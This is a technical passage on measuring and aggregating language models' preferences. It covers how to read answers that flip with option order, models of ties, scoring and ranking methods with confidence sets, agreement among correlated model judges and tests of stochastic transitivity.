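### What does it mean when the answer flips with the order?

Mazeika and colleagues interpret such flips as indifference, and suggest that some models express it by always picking "A" when a question doesn't allow them to say so. In one of their examples, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money. It picked the money in both orders when offered $10,000, and the car in both orders when offered $1,000. At $3,000 it answered "A" whichever option was A. In pairs without a clear preference, GPT-4o often favoured A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B.

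Mazeika and colleagues tested this idea by fitting a utility to each outcome twice, once with the answers averaged over both orders and once without. Averaging turns "always A" into a 50–50 split. Across a wide range of models, the utilities fitted to averaged answers predicted choices held back from the fitting much better. They call this strong evidence that the flips represent indifference.

The experiment shows that models with order effects can still have meaningful preferences, but it is weaker evidence of indifference. Suppose a slight preference for the money adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing it, and a bias towards whichever option comes first adds 2 to the log-odds of that option. The model then picks the money 92% of the time when it comes first and 18% when it comes second. Its answer usually flips with the order, although it isn't indifferent. Averaging over both orders would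 improve the predictions here too, because it removes most of the bias. The car example fits this explanation equally well, since $1,000 and $10,000 could be far enough from the car's value for the preference to outweigh the bias.

Karnysheva and colleagues define two options as tied if the model's choice changes when their order is swapped. They ask about each pair in both orders and record each answer as "x", "y", "indifferent" or invalid. Option x counts as at least as good as y if the model answers "x" or "indifferent" in either order. If it answers "x" once and "y" once, each option is at least as good as the other, so they tie. A single "indifferent" also produces a tie, even if the other answer is "x". If both answers are invalid, the pair is left unranked.

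When the model answers only once in each order, chance creates many of these ties. If it picks B over C 64% of the time regardless of order, its two answers both favour B 41% of the time, both favour C 13% of the time, and conflict 46% of the time, which produces a tie. The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak warned in 1959 that reading every inconsistent choice as indifference would probably make indifference "all-pervasive" (quoted in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis*, 2024).

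In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether to take $100 today or $105 tomorrow, with the options in both orders. They counted an order-dependent answer as a failure of completeness rather than as indifference. The models could answer "Indifferent", so they didn't need to express indifference by always picking A. Indifference is therefore a less plausible explanation for flips in their data than in forced choices. But a flip doesn't establish incompleteness either, since it could come from position bias or chance.

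Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models choose more decisively and more consistently across versions of a question, and took this as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming more complete. This is hard to reconcile with reading flips as indifference, because a model that was indifferent between all 500 outcomes in their study would still have complete preferences.

Other researchers discard the pairs that flip, as in the DracoGPT study of charts. This is reasonable if the flips are mostly noise, but it removes the pairs most likely to be ties.

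Asking the question many times in each order could separate these explanations, as could improving one option slightly, for example by raising $3,000 to $3,100.

| Explanation of the flip | Repeated answers in each order | After a slight improvement to one option |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, with position as the tie-breaker | Nearly always the same position | The improved option wins in both orders |
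| Incomparability, with position as the tie-breaker | Nearly always the same position | The answer still follows position |
| A weak preference outweighed by a position bias | Mostly the same position, but more reliably in one order | The answer still follows position, unless the improvement outweighs the bias |
| Chance | Both options appear in each order | The shares shift towards the improved option |

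The improved option should also be compared with the original. If the model picks $3,100 over $3,000 in both orders, the improvement is large enough to overcome any position bias of ordinary strength. If its choice between $3,100 and the car still flips with the order, position bias alone is a poor explanation. If GPT-4o's choices flip when the car is compared with every sum from $2,000 to $6,000, the model can't be indifferent between the car and all of those sums, because it would then also have to be indifferent between $2,000 and $6,000.

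Until someone runs such tests, it is best to record a flip as an order effect, and to record the pair as undetermined unless the balanced share is enough to classify it.

### Indifference or incomparability?

Improving one option slightly is also the classic way to tell indifference from incomparability, as in the example of the pyramids and the panda. Suppose a model splits evenly between writing a poem and fixing a bug, with no order effect. The researcher then offers a version of the poem task with a free choice of subject, and the model picks it over the original 95% of the time. If the model still splits evenly between this improved version and the bug fix, the two tasks are probably incomparable.

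Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argued that an observer may be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness by choices alone, although economists had long assumed that choices could reveal only complete preferences. Their criterion, as Ok and Tserenjigmid describe it, is that indifferent options must be interchangeable. If x and y are indifferent, then x beats a third option exactly when y does, and loses to it exactly when y does.

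Ok and Tserenjigmid apply this to choice probabilities. In one of their examples, someone splits evenly between x and y and between x and z, but always chooses y over z. The poem example has the same pattern, with the bug fix as x, the better poem task as y and the original as z. No ranking with ties can produce this pattern, because x would have to be tied with both y and z while y ranks above z. An incomplete ranking can produce it if y ranks above z and x is unranked against both.

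Their formal rule counts y as preferred to z only if y wins every time. For language models, the rule would have to accept a near-unanimous share instead, so the verdict again depends on the cut-off. The criterion also depends on which other options are in the study. Two options may look interchangeable only because nobody has tried the third option that would separate them. Even with enough options, the criterion is partly a convention, because choices alone can't prove it wrong. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) showed that choices that fit some incomplete ranking also fit one that satisfies the criterion.

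In the four-task example, the finding of indifference between C and D is based only on their direct comparison. If they are interchangeable, B should do equally well against both, but B won 64% of answers against C and 55% against D. Assuming independent answers, this nine-point gap isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.07), but its 95% interval extends to about 19 points. The data therefore support a tie between C and D in direct comparison but don't show that they are interchangeable.

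### Differences too small to notice

An option can also be level with two others because the differences are too small to notice, as with the cups of coffee that differ by one grain of sugar. In 1956 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce described such preferences with a structure called a semiorder. Each option x has a utility U(x), and there is a fixed threshold δ. The rule is

x ≻ y if and only if U(x) − U(y) > δ

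Utility differences smaller than δ count as ties. Strict preference is still transitive, but ties are not. If δ is 1 and tasks B, D and C have utilities of 2, 1.2 and 0.5, then B beats C, while D ties with both. This matches the result for λ = 0.7, which no weak order could represent.

A semiorder can therefore produce the same choices as incomparability. The bug fix might lie between the two versions of the poem task, less than δ from each. A second improvement to the poem task can rule this out. If the model clearly prefers a third version to the second, and the second to the first, the third is more than 2δ above the first. The bug fix can't be within δ of both, so in a semiorder it must lose to the third version or beat the first. If the model still splits evenly between the bug fix and each of the three versions, its choices fit incomparability but not a semiorder.

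Ok and Tserenjigmid define indifference more strictly than Luce did. They call two options indifferent only if the difference between them is unnoticeable and both are noticeably different from the same other options. Neighbouring cups of coffee would generally fail this test and count as incomparable, because some cup further along the row is noticeably sweeter than one of them but not the other.

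The margin in an equivalence test works much like Luce's threshold. Suppose choice probabilities follow a single scale of log-odds, and the model picks X over Y 58% of the time and Y over Z 58% of the time. Both rates are inside a margin of 40% to 60%. But the log-odds add up, so the model picks X over Z about 66% of the time, which is outside the margin. Even perfect measurements would show X tied with Y, Y tied with Z, and X preferred to Z. Any margin wider than zero can produce this pattern, so it isn't evidence that the model is inconsistent.

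### Models of ties

If the question allows "no preference", there are three possible answers, and the statistical model has to predict how often each occurs. The two classic models give every option i a positive strength πᵢ. In the model that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967, the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + θπⱼ)

where θ is at least 1. The probability that j beats i has the same form with i and j exchanged, and whatever remains is the probability of a tie. This is a random version of Luce's threshold. Each comparison produces a noisy difference between the options, and the result is a tie if the difference is smaller than ln θ.

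Roger Davidson's model of 1970 gives ties a term of their own:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

Here ν is zero or more, and a larger value makes ties more common. Among answers that aren't ties, the odds of i against j are always πᵢ/πⱼ. The strengths are therefore easy to interpret, and dropping the ties doesn't change those odds if the model is correct.

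If θ = 2 in one model and ν = 1 in the other, both models predict that two equally strong options tie one third of the time. Their predictions differ when one option is four times as strong as the other.

| Model | Stronger option wins | Tie | Weaker option wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Kupper, θ = 2 | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% |

In both models, ties are most common between options of equal strength. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this holds when people compare language models. On the websites studied, a user sends a request to two anonymous models and picks the better answer or declares a draw. Draws made up roughly 30–40% of the results. Rating systems usually move the two models' ratings closer together after a draw.

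Tang and colleagues turned off these updates in four rating systems, using three datasets with about 160,000 comparisons in total. Predictions of later results, including draws, became 0.5–3.0% more accurate on average, in relative terms. Leaving out the same number of updates at random made almost no difference. Draws were hardly more common between models with similar ratings. They were 37% more likely for requests that GPT-4.1 rated as the easiest and 35% more likely for those it rated as the most objective, where two good models are likely to give the same answer.

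A draw may therefore reflect the question more than the two options. The gains in accuracy were small, and human users judged these comparisons, so the result may not apply to language models' own preferences. But the same problem could easily arise there. If a model compares two writing styles across many topics, some topics may not allow the styles to differ. Ties on those topics wouldn't show that the model likes the styles equally, and a statistical model of ties could allow for this by giving each topic its own value of ν.

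### Can a neutral option settle the matter?

An experiment can penalize people for misreporting indifference. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift cards. One menu, drawn at random, determined their reward. Anyone who had chosen everything on it received a random item from it, which was a risk for people who weren't indifferent. People who had chosen only some items could pick one of them at the end, but lost part of their cash payment if they switched to an item they hadn't chosen. Participants chose both items in 16% of the two-item menus. Of the 100 people whose choices came reasonably close to a consistent ranking, 83% had at least one tie in the ranking that best fitted their choices.

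A neutral answer from a language model is harder to interpret because it isn't clear what would replace the cash penalty. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) lists several reasons why people decline to choose: the options may be too similar, neither may be good enough, both may be very attractive, or they may be incomparable. Only the first is close to indifference. In an example from Tak and colleagues, a small Qwen model answered "Indifferent" when choosing between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly wrote that the answer was hard to determine without an interest rate, which describes missing information rather than a tie.

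*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' choices match a *stated* lack of preference. Models chose on behalf of invented users, for instance between a vivid orange phone case and a muted grey one. The prompt described the user's attitude to risk. When the prompt also said that the user had no colour preference, changing the attitude to risk should not have affected the choice, but it shifted the choice probability by more than 15 percentage points in 38–76% of 477 test cases, depending on the model. When the prompt gave the user a definite colour preference, shifts this large occurred in at most 3.6% of cases.

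The models often reported correctly that the user had no preference, but their choices still shifted. Ren and colleagues call this the neutrality gap. The study concerns simulated users' preferences, not the models' own, but it shows that an accurate statement of indifference doesn't guarantee matching choices.

Ren and colleagues also point out that neutral choices don't have to split evenly. Someone with no preference about colour might always take the brighter case out of habit. Balancing the order of the options wouldn't remove this habit, and an equivalence test would miss the indifference. Slightly improving the grey case could reveal the indifference, because someone who chose the brighter case only to break a tie should switch once the grey one has any real advantage.

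Changing the question didn't reliably close the gap. When Ren and colleagues told two models to pick the first option in case of a tie, 30–90% of the questions remained sensitive to the irrelevant trait. This is some evidence against the idea that models already use position to express indifference, although the instruction applied to a simulated user. Adding an explicit "indifferent" answer also failed. In some cases the irrelevant trait still caused large shifts. With OLMo-2-32B, the effect of the user's attitude to risk on questions about risk fell to 13–29% of its original size, probably because the model also chose the neutral answer when the user had a clear preference.

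Researchers who offer a neutral answer should therefore include control pairs to learn how each model uses it. A model should mostly answer neutrally when both options describe the same task, but not when the options are $20 and $30. In tests by Tak and colleagues, a small Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that "Indifferent" was correct because an AI can't receive money, but then chose the $30.

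## How are pairwise results from one or several models combined into an ordering?

In the tests on the four-task example, A beats the other three tasks, B beats C, and C and D are level. The result for B against D is undetermined. To turn these results into an ordering, a researcher has to decide how to treat the undetermined pair and how much the size of each win should count.

### Counting wins

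Copeland scoring gives an option one point for each option it beats and half a point for each tie. (Li's version, which scores wins, ties and losses as +1, 0 and −1, produces the same order.) Copeland scoring has no category for undetermined pairs, so the simplest approach is to count B against D as a tie.

The average win share uses the size of each win instead. For N options it is

bᵢ = [1/(N − 1)] × Σⱼ pᵢⱼ

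where pᵢⱼ is the share of answers that pick i over j. Chawla and colleagues call this the Borda count, after an eighteenth-century voting rule.

| Task | Copeland score | Average win share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.960 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.410 |
| D | 1 | 0.322 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.308 |

Both methods rank D above C, although C won their direct comparison by 103 answers to 97. D ranks higher because it won 90 answers against B, while C won only 72. This indirect evidence is reasonable to use but weak. The gap between their average shares is 0.013, less than half its standard error. The Copeland gap depends entirely on the undetermined pair of B and D. If more samples showed that B beats D, C and D would tie at half a point each.

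Average win shares also depend on which options are in the study. Without task B, C's average would be 0.283 and D's 0.258, so C would rank above D even though the model's answers had not changed. Either score would rank the options in any table, including one filled in by coin tosses, so neither is evidence that the model has an ordering.

### Grouping options linked by ties

Karnysheva and colleagues propose a method that merges options instead of scoring them.

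1. Draw an arrow from x to y if x is at least as good as y. A strict preference produces one arrow and a tie produces two, one in each direction.
2. Put two options in the same group if it is possible to follow arrows from each to the other. Mathematicians call these groups strongly connected components.
3. Rank the groups in the direction of the remaining arrows, and treat the options within a group as tied.

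In the four-task example, arrows run from B to C, from C to D and from D back to B. The method therefore ranks A above a tied group of B, C and D. The tie discards the preference for B over C, one of the clearer results.

If the undetermined pair produces no arrows, no path leads back to B, and the result is A ≻ B ≻ C ~ D. Leaving the pair out seems better than recording a tie that nobody has established. But this ordering ranks B above D, which follows only if C and D are exactly level. They may differ slightly and still have passed the equivalence test.

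Karnysheva and colleagues tried Copeland scoring and the components method on a problem from the car industry, in which a voice assistant has to decide which of 40 personal objects, such as an umbrella, matter most on a given trip. They invented a user with preferences in 23 contexts, which combined destinations and weather, and compared each method's ordering with the user's. The table shows the share of the user's strict preferences that each method reproduced.

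| Method | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland scoring | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Pairwise answers, not combined | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Numerical ratings | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Components | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

(GPT-4's figure for uncombined answers covers only 21 contexts. Asking for a full ranking scored 0.94 with GPT-4, but only 7 of its 23 rankings were valid.)

Copeland scoring did better than the raw pairwise answers, probably because an inconsistent answer about one pair matters less when each object is compared with 39 others. The components method did badly because a few conflicting answers are enough to link most of the objects. With GPT-4 it produced about two groups per context, while the user's preferences had between three and four. Copeland scoring produced 24.5 levels, far too many, but this measure doesn't penalise extra distinctions. A random strict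 ranking would reproduce about half of the user's strict preferences.

### Fitting a score to each option

A fitted model gives every option a score and chooses the scores that best predict the answers. The most common is the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / [exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)]

Here θᵢ is the score of option i. The difference between two scores is the log-odds of choosing one option over the other. Adding the same number to every score leaves these differences, and therefore the predictions, unchanged, so a researcher can set one score to zero. With C set to zero, the scores from the four-task data are 0.05 for D, 0.39 for B and 3.34 for A.

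| Pair | Observed share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 96% | 95% |
| A over C | 95% | 97% |
| A over D | 97% | 96% |
| B over C | 64% | 60% |
| B over D | 55% | 58% |
| C over D | 51.5% | 49% |

When every pair has the same number of answers, Bradley-Terry scores always produce the same order as average win shares. They are more useful when the numbers differ or some pairs have none. An option that has faced only weak opponents will have a high win share, and the scores correct for this. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that the comparisons must connect all the options. If a model has compared jokes only with jokes and cities only with cities, its answers can't determine how a joke ranks against a city.

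Unlike a ranking, the scores show how far apart the items are. A is almost nine times as far above B as B is above D. But the scores depend on the strong assumption that odds multiply along a chain. If the odds are 2 to 1 for X over Y and 3 to 1 for Y over Z, they must be 6 to 1 for X over Z. Whether a model's answers follow this rule must be tested separately.

Mazeika and colleagues used a different model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each outcome x has a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment:

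P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Giving each outcome its own variance allows choices to be more erratic for some outcomes than for others. If two means are one unit apart and both standard deviations are 1, the outcome with the higher mean is chosen 76% of the time. If one standard deviation rises to 3, that falls to 62%.

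The formula assumes that the utilities vary independently. This assumption would be false if, for example, some wordings drew attention to money and raised the utilities of every cash prize at once.

Mazeika and colleagues' adaptive choice of pairs worked in rounds.

1. Compare each outcome with the same number of randomly chosen others, and fit the model.
2. Among the pairs not yet tried, find those whose fitted means are close together and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons.
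3. Ask about a batch of these pairs, relaxing both criteria if too few qualify.
4. Refit the model and repeat.

This concentrates the questions on close calls, so popular outcomes mostly face other popular outcomes and raw win shares are misleading. The fitted utilities account for this. An optional last step treats the fitted model's own confident predictions as extra data, which can't add information about the language model.

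Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities for 23 language models and found that the utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. They treated a prediction as correct if it favoured the same outcome as the model did, so a predicted share of 55% counted as correct even if the true share was 95%. The result therefore supports the order of the utilities more than the distances between them.

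Some of their best-known findings depend on distances. To compare the value that GPT-4o places on lives in different countries, they fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives, and then worked out which numbers have equal utility. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such ratios are sensitive to small errors. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, a vertical gap of 2.3a between them becomes a tenfold exchange rate, and a gap of 4.6a becomes a hundredfold one. The direction of the difference is more secure than the number ten.

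The gaps between Bradley-Terry scores also depend on how random the answers are. For single-token answers to one prompt, halving the temperature doubles every gap without changing the order of the scores. A bigger gap in one language model than in another may therefore mean only that the first model's answers vary less.

### How certain is each position?

Scores put options in a full order even when the data can't separate neighbouring ones. Avelar Menendez and colleagues calculate a rank confidence set, which is the range of positions that an option could plausibly occupy.

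1. Fit the scores.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for the difference between every two scores, wide enough that all the intervals are correct together 95% of the time.
3. Treat a pair as resolved if its interval excludes zero.
4. For each option, count the options that are clearly above it and those that are clearly below it. With M options, its possible positions run from (number above + 1) to (M − number below).

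If all the intervals are correct, every resolved pair is in the right order, so all the rank sets are correct. The intervals must be for differences between items, because two items' individual intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is clear. The public leaderboard LMArena, which ranks language models by users' votes, shows a tie when two models' individual intervals overlap, so it can miss a clear difference.

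For four options, simultaneous confidence intervals extend about 2.57 standard errors each way, compared with 1.96 for a single interval. The table applies this to the four-task example, first treating all 200 answers per pair as independent, then assuming they are equivalent to only 100 independent answers, roughly the number implied by the design effect for an intraclass correlation of 0.1.

| Difference in score | Estimate | Interval, 200 answers | Interval, 100 answers |
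|---|---|---|---|
| B minus C | 0.39 | 0.10 to 0.68 | −0.02 to 0.81 |
| B minus D | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.63 | −0.07 to 0.75 |
| C minus D | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | −0.46 to 0.36 |

Task A is clearly first with either 100 or 200 independent answers. With 200, B is second, and C and D could each be third or fourth. With 100, B, C and D could each be anywhere from second to fourth, so the result is a partial order that only places A above the other three. B, C and D are unranked among themselves because there are too few answers, which doesn't imply that they are incomparable for the model.

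With 200 answers, the fitted scores distinguish B from D, which the direct comparison could not do. The extra precision comes from the other pairs, mainly B's win over C and the near-even split between C and D. It is valid only if one score per task describes the answers well. Answers to the same wording are correlated, so it is safest to calculate the standard errors by resampling whole wordings instead of individual answers.

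Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied the method to ten language models, using the relevant human judgements from a dataset of about 140,000 comparisons. They let each model's score depend on the type of request. For requests tagged only as mathematics, Qwen-Max had the highest estimated rank, but its rank set ran from first to seventh. For requests tagged only as highly specific, Grok-4 was clearly first, while the other nine models' rank sets each covered at least five positions. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) had already built similar sets from win rates. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends rank sets to comparisons chosen adaptively, which is how Mazeika and colleagues chose theirs.

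### Pooling answers from several models

The simplest way to combine several models is to pool all their answers as if they came from one model. This gives more weight to models with strong preferences. Suppose three models choose B over C in 95%, 45% and 45% of their answers. The pooled share for B is 62%, but two of the three models choose C more often. If each model instead gets one vote, C wins. Pooling suits a question about the average answer that users of these models receive, provided each model is weighted by how much people use it, while voting suits a question about how many models prefer B.

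Pooling can also hide opposed camps. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of people ranking six options, *a* to *f*. In the first group, 60% rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *f* and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The second group is split evenly between ten different rankings. Both groups produce identical pairwise shares, so Bradley-Terry gives the same order for both, with *f* last, even though *f* is the favourite of 40% of the first group and everyone in the second ranks it fourth.

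Haghtalab and colleagues propose that, for any option outside the top *k*, at most 1/*k* of the judges should prefer it to all of the top *k*. The usual top three in the first group violates this rule, because 40% of the judges prefer *f* to all three. Their method for finding better rankings needs several comparisons from each judge, which are hard to get from website visitors but easy to get from a language model.

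### Measuring agreement

When each model is one judge, a natural first step is to measure how much the judges agree. The usual measure is Kendall's W, which *Quantifying Divergence in Inter-LLM Communication Through API Retrieval and Ranking* (2026) applied to five language models that each ranked ten software interfaces. If m judges rank n options and Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks of option i, then

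W = 12 Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / [m² (n³ − n)]

where R̄ is the average rank sum. W is 1 if all the judges give the same ranking and 0 if the rank sums are all equal. Rankings with ties need average ranks and a small correction to the denominator.

W is the Friedman statistic Q on a different scale, since Q = m(n − 1)W. As *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) explains, W describes how strong the common ordering is, while the Friedman test checks whether there is one. In the earlier Friedman example, where every wording ranked A first but B, C and D did not differ, Q was 36, so W is 0.6. A W of 0.6 can therefore mean complete agreement about one option and none about the rest.

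W also has a baseline above zero. *GYROval* notes that m judges who rank at random have an expected W of 1/m, so two random judges average 0.5. The average correlation between pairs of judges' rankings, (mW − 1)/(m − 1), is easier to interpret.

Kendall's W can't distinguish the two groups that Haghtalab and colleagues describe, because both have the same pairwise shares, which determine the rank sums used to calculate W. With ten judges, W is 0.04 and the average correlation between judges is −0.07 in both groups. The individual correlations reveal the camps in the first group, where each is exactly +1 or −1. A study with several models should therefore report the full table of correlations between them as well as W.

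### Majority cycles

Majority votes can form a cycle even if every model has a consistent ranking. Suppose one model ranks A ≻ B ≻ C, a second ranks B ≻ C ≻ A, and a third ranks C ≻ A ≻ B. Two of the three rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. Chawla and colleagues trace this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet later made it famous as the voting paradox.

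If three judges picked their rankings of three options at random, a cycle would appear one time in eighteen. The risk grows with the number of options. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about how judges vary, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as options are added. Judges who largely agree produce far fewer cycles.

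Copeland scores, average win shares and the components method all turn the three-model cycle into a three-way tie. Three indifferent models would produce the same tie, although here every model has a strict favourite.

### Ranking only where the judges agree

Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025), in *Selective Preference Aggregation*, avoid this by leaving contested pairs unranked. The researcher chooses a limit τ below one half, and the result may rank one option above another only if at most a fraction τ of the judges disagree. The result arranges the options in tiers. Two options in the same tier are *not compared*, which is a weaker claim than a tie.

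The algorithm resembles the components method. It draws an arrow from i to j if more than a fraction τ of the judges rank i above or level with j, because placing j above i would then overrule too many of them. A judge who ranks two options level counts as disagreeing with either order. Options share a tier if each can be reached from the other by following the arrows.

Suppose ten models rank the four tasks. All ten put A first, eight prefer B to C, seven prefer B to D, and six prefer C to D.

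| Limit τ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.1 or 0.2 | A above {B, C, D} |
| 0.3 | A above B, and B above {C, D} |
| 0.4 | A above B above C above D |

At τ = 0.2, B and C share a tier even though 80% of the models prefer B, because too many models disagree about how D compares with both of them. A tiered ordering cannot place B above C while leaving D unranked, though a partial order without tiers could.

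Kadekodi and colleagues tested the method on five sets of human preferences and published rankings. For 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, a complete order appeared only at τ = 0.48, so some comparisons in that order went against the preferences of nearly half the people. An ordinary ranking of the same data would not show this.

The tiers were also stable. Deleting a random 10% of the preferences reversed no selective comparisons in any of the five datasets. On rankings of law schools, the same test reversed 1.1% of Copeland's comparisons on average and 29.5% of those from a method that minimises total disagreement. Adding a new option can merge tiers but cannot reverse the order of two existing options. Average win shares lack this guarantee, and removing task B reversed the order of C and D.

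The drawback is that the method orders fewer pairs. When many preferences are missing, it can put every item in a single tier. This is less of a problem with language models, since researchers can ask each one about every pair. But they still have to estimate each model's preferences from samples, and the method treats its inputs as certain. It is safest to enter an undetermined pair as an indifference. Kadekodi and colleagues prove that if missing preferences are entered this way, any comparison in the result will still hold once the real preferences are known.

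### Are language models independent judges?

If ten models learned from much the same text, eight of them preferring B to C is weaker evidence than it looks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes when they judge which of two responses is better. They divided the number of judges by the design effect, using the average correlation between the judges' errors in place of the intraclass correlation. Their main panel had ten judges, with five open-weight models each given two prompts. The average correlation was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

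More accurate models made more correlated errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and the three together were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A panel of six frontier models was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding weaker open-weight models raised this to 3.8.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar pattern with nine models from seven families, which were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. As a panel grows, this number approaches 1 divided by the average correlation between judges, so adding more similar models could not have raised it above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

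Both studies measured errors against a reference answer, which preferences don't have. Mazeika and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that the utilities of 23 models became more similar as the models became more capable. They suggest that overlapping training data is the cause, but didn't test this. Hossain and colleagues tested another possible cause, training on preferences, by applying it to three small models. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, which is some evidence against this kind of training as the main cause.

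Whether the correlation between models matters depends on the claim. If a study reports that eight of its ten models prefer B, the correlation doesn't matter, because the statement is only a count. If the study concludes that language models in general tend to prefer B, or that B is probably the better option, ten models with a correlation of 0.56 would provide less evidence than two independent models. A sign test that treats the ten as independent would greatly overstate the evidence.

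Removing a group of similar judges and recalculating W shows whether the agreement depends on them. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) did this with languages as the judges, ranking test questions by difficulty. European languages gave very similar rankings, which could have inflated W, but removing all the Indo-European languages raised W in every case, so the agreement didn't depend on that cluster. The same check would work with models from one company or family.

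### How far apart are two orderings?

Researchers often need to compare two orderings, such as those of two models or those that two methods produce from the same answers. The Kendall distance counts the pairs that the two orderings rank in opposite directions. To handle ties, a version with a penalty p adds p for each pair that is tied in one ordering but not in the other:

K⁽ᵖ⁾ = (number of reversed pairs) + p × (number of pairs tied in only one ordering)

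With p = 0.5, which *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) also uses, the majority ordering A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D is at distance 1 from the Copeland ordering A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C, because only C and D are reversed. It is at distance 1.5 from the components ordering A ≻ B ~ C ~ D, which ties three pairs. The largest possible distance for four options is 6.

*Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) reports that K⁽ᵖ⁾ is a proper distance only if p is between 0.5 and 1. In the example with four tasks, the ordering A ≻ B ≻ C ~ D is p away from both the majority ordering and the Copeland ordering. If p were less than 0.5, the path between those two through the tied ordering would be shorter than the direct distance. If p were 0, an ordering in which everything is tied would be at distance zero from every other ordering.

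The formula is for ties. Applying it to undetermined pairs would penalize missing evidence as if it were disagreement, so it is better to compare only the pairs that both orderings rank or tie, and to report how many pairs were left out.

Karnysheva and colleagues also used K⁽ᵖ⁾, with p = 0.5, to measure the distance between each method's ordering of the 40 objects and the user's, where a lower distance means a closer match. The results reversed their earlier ones. With GPT-4, the average distance was 241.5 for Copeland scoring, 191.6 for numerical ratings and 170.7 for the components method. They therefore recommend the components method when an application has to match the user's ties as well as strict preferences.

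That recommendation looks doubtful. With Llama 2, the components method produced an average of 1.04 groups, so it must have tied all 40 objects in 22 of the 23 contexts, yet its average distance was only 176.9. GPT-4's distance of 170.7 is therefore barely better than having no ranking, and GPT-4's numerical ratings did worse than having no ranking. A distance between two orderings is hard to interpret unless the study also reports the distance for an ordering that ties everything.

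## Can a single ordering explain the answers?

Scoring methods always produce an ordering, so researchers check whether it describes the answers well by comparing choice probabilities across pairs. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should also favour A over C. Researchers use several conditions, which differ in how strong that preference should be.

### Transitivity for probabilities

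Here, p(A, B) is the probability that a model picks A over B. If p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least one half, each stochastic transitivity condition sets a minimum for p(A, C).

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires p(A, C) to be at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the smaller of p(A, B) and p(B, C).
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the larger of the two.

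Weak transitivity holds exactly when the majority rule gives a weak order. Strong transitivity also requires that, when A is preferred to B and B to C, the choice between A and C is at least as clear as the choice within either neighbouring pair, because A and C are further apart.

The mixture condition starts from a different idea. Imagine that a model has several orderings, draws one at random for each question and answers accordingly. If 70% of the draws rank A above B and 70% rank B above C, at least 40% must do both, and those draws also rank A above C. In general,

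p(A, C) ≥ p(A, B) + p(B, C) − 1

The table shows the smallest p(A, C) that each condition allows.

| p(A, B) and p(B, C) | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The mixture condition is easy to meet when preferences are mild but hard to meet when they are nearly unanimous. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives examples showing that neither the mixture condition nor weak transitivity implies the other. If p(A, B) and p(B, C) are 0.6 and p(A, C) is 0.4, a mixture fits but weak transitivity fails. If p(A, B) and p(B, C) are 1 and p(A, C) is 0.5, weak transitivity holds but no mixture fits.

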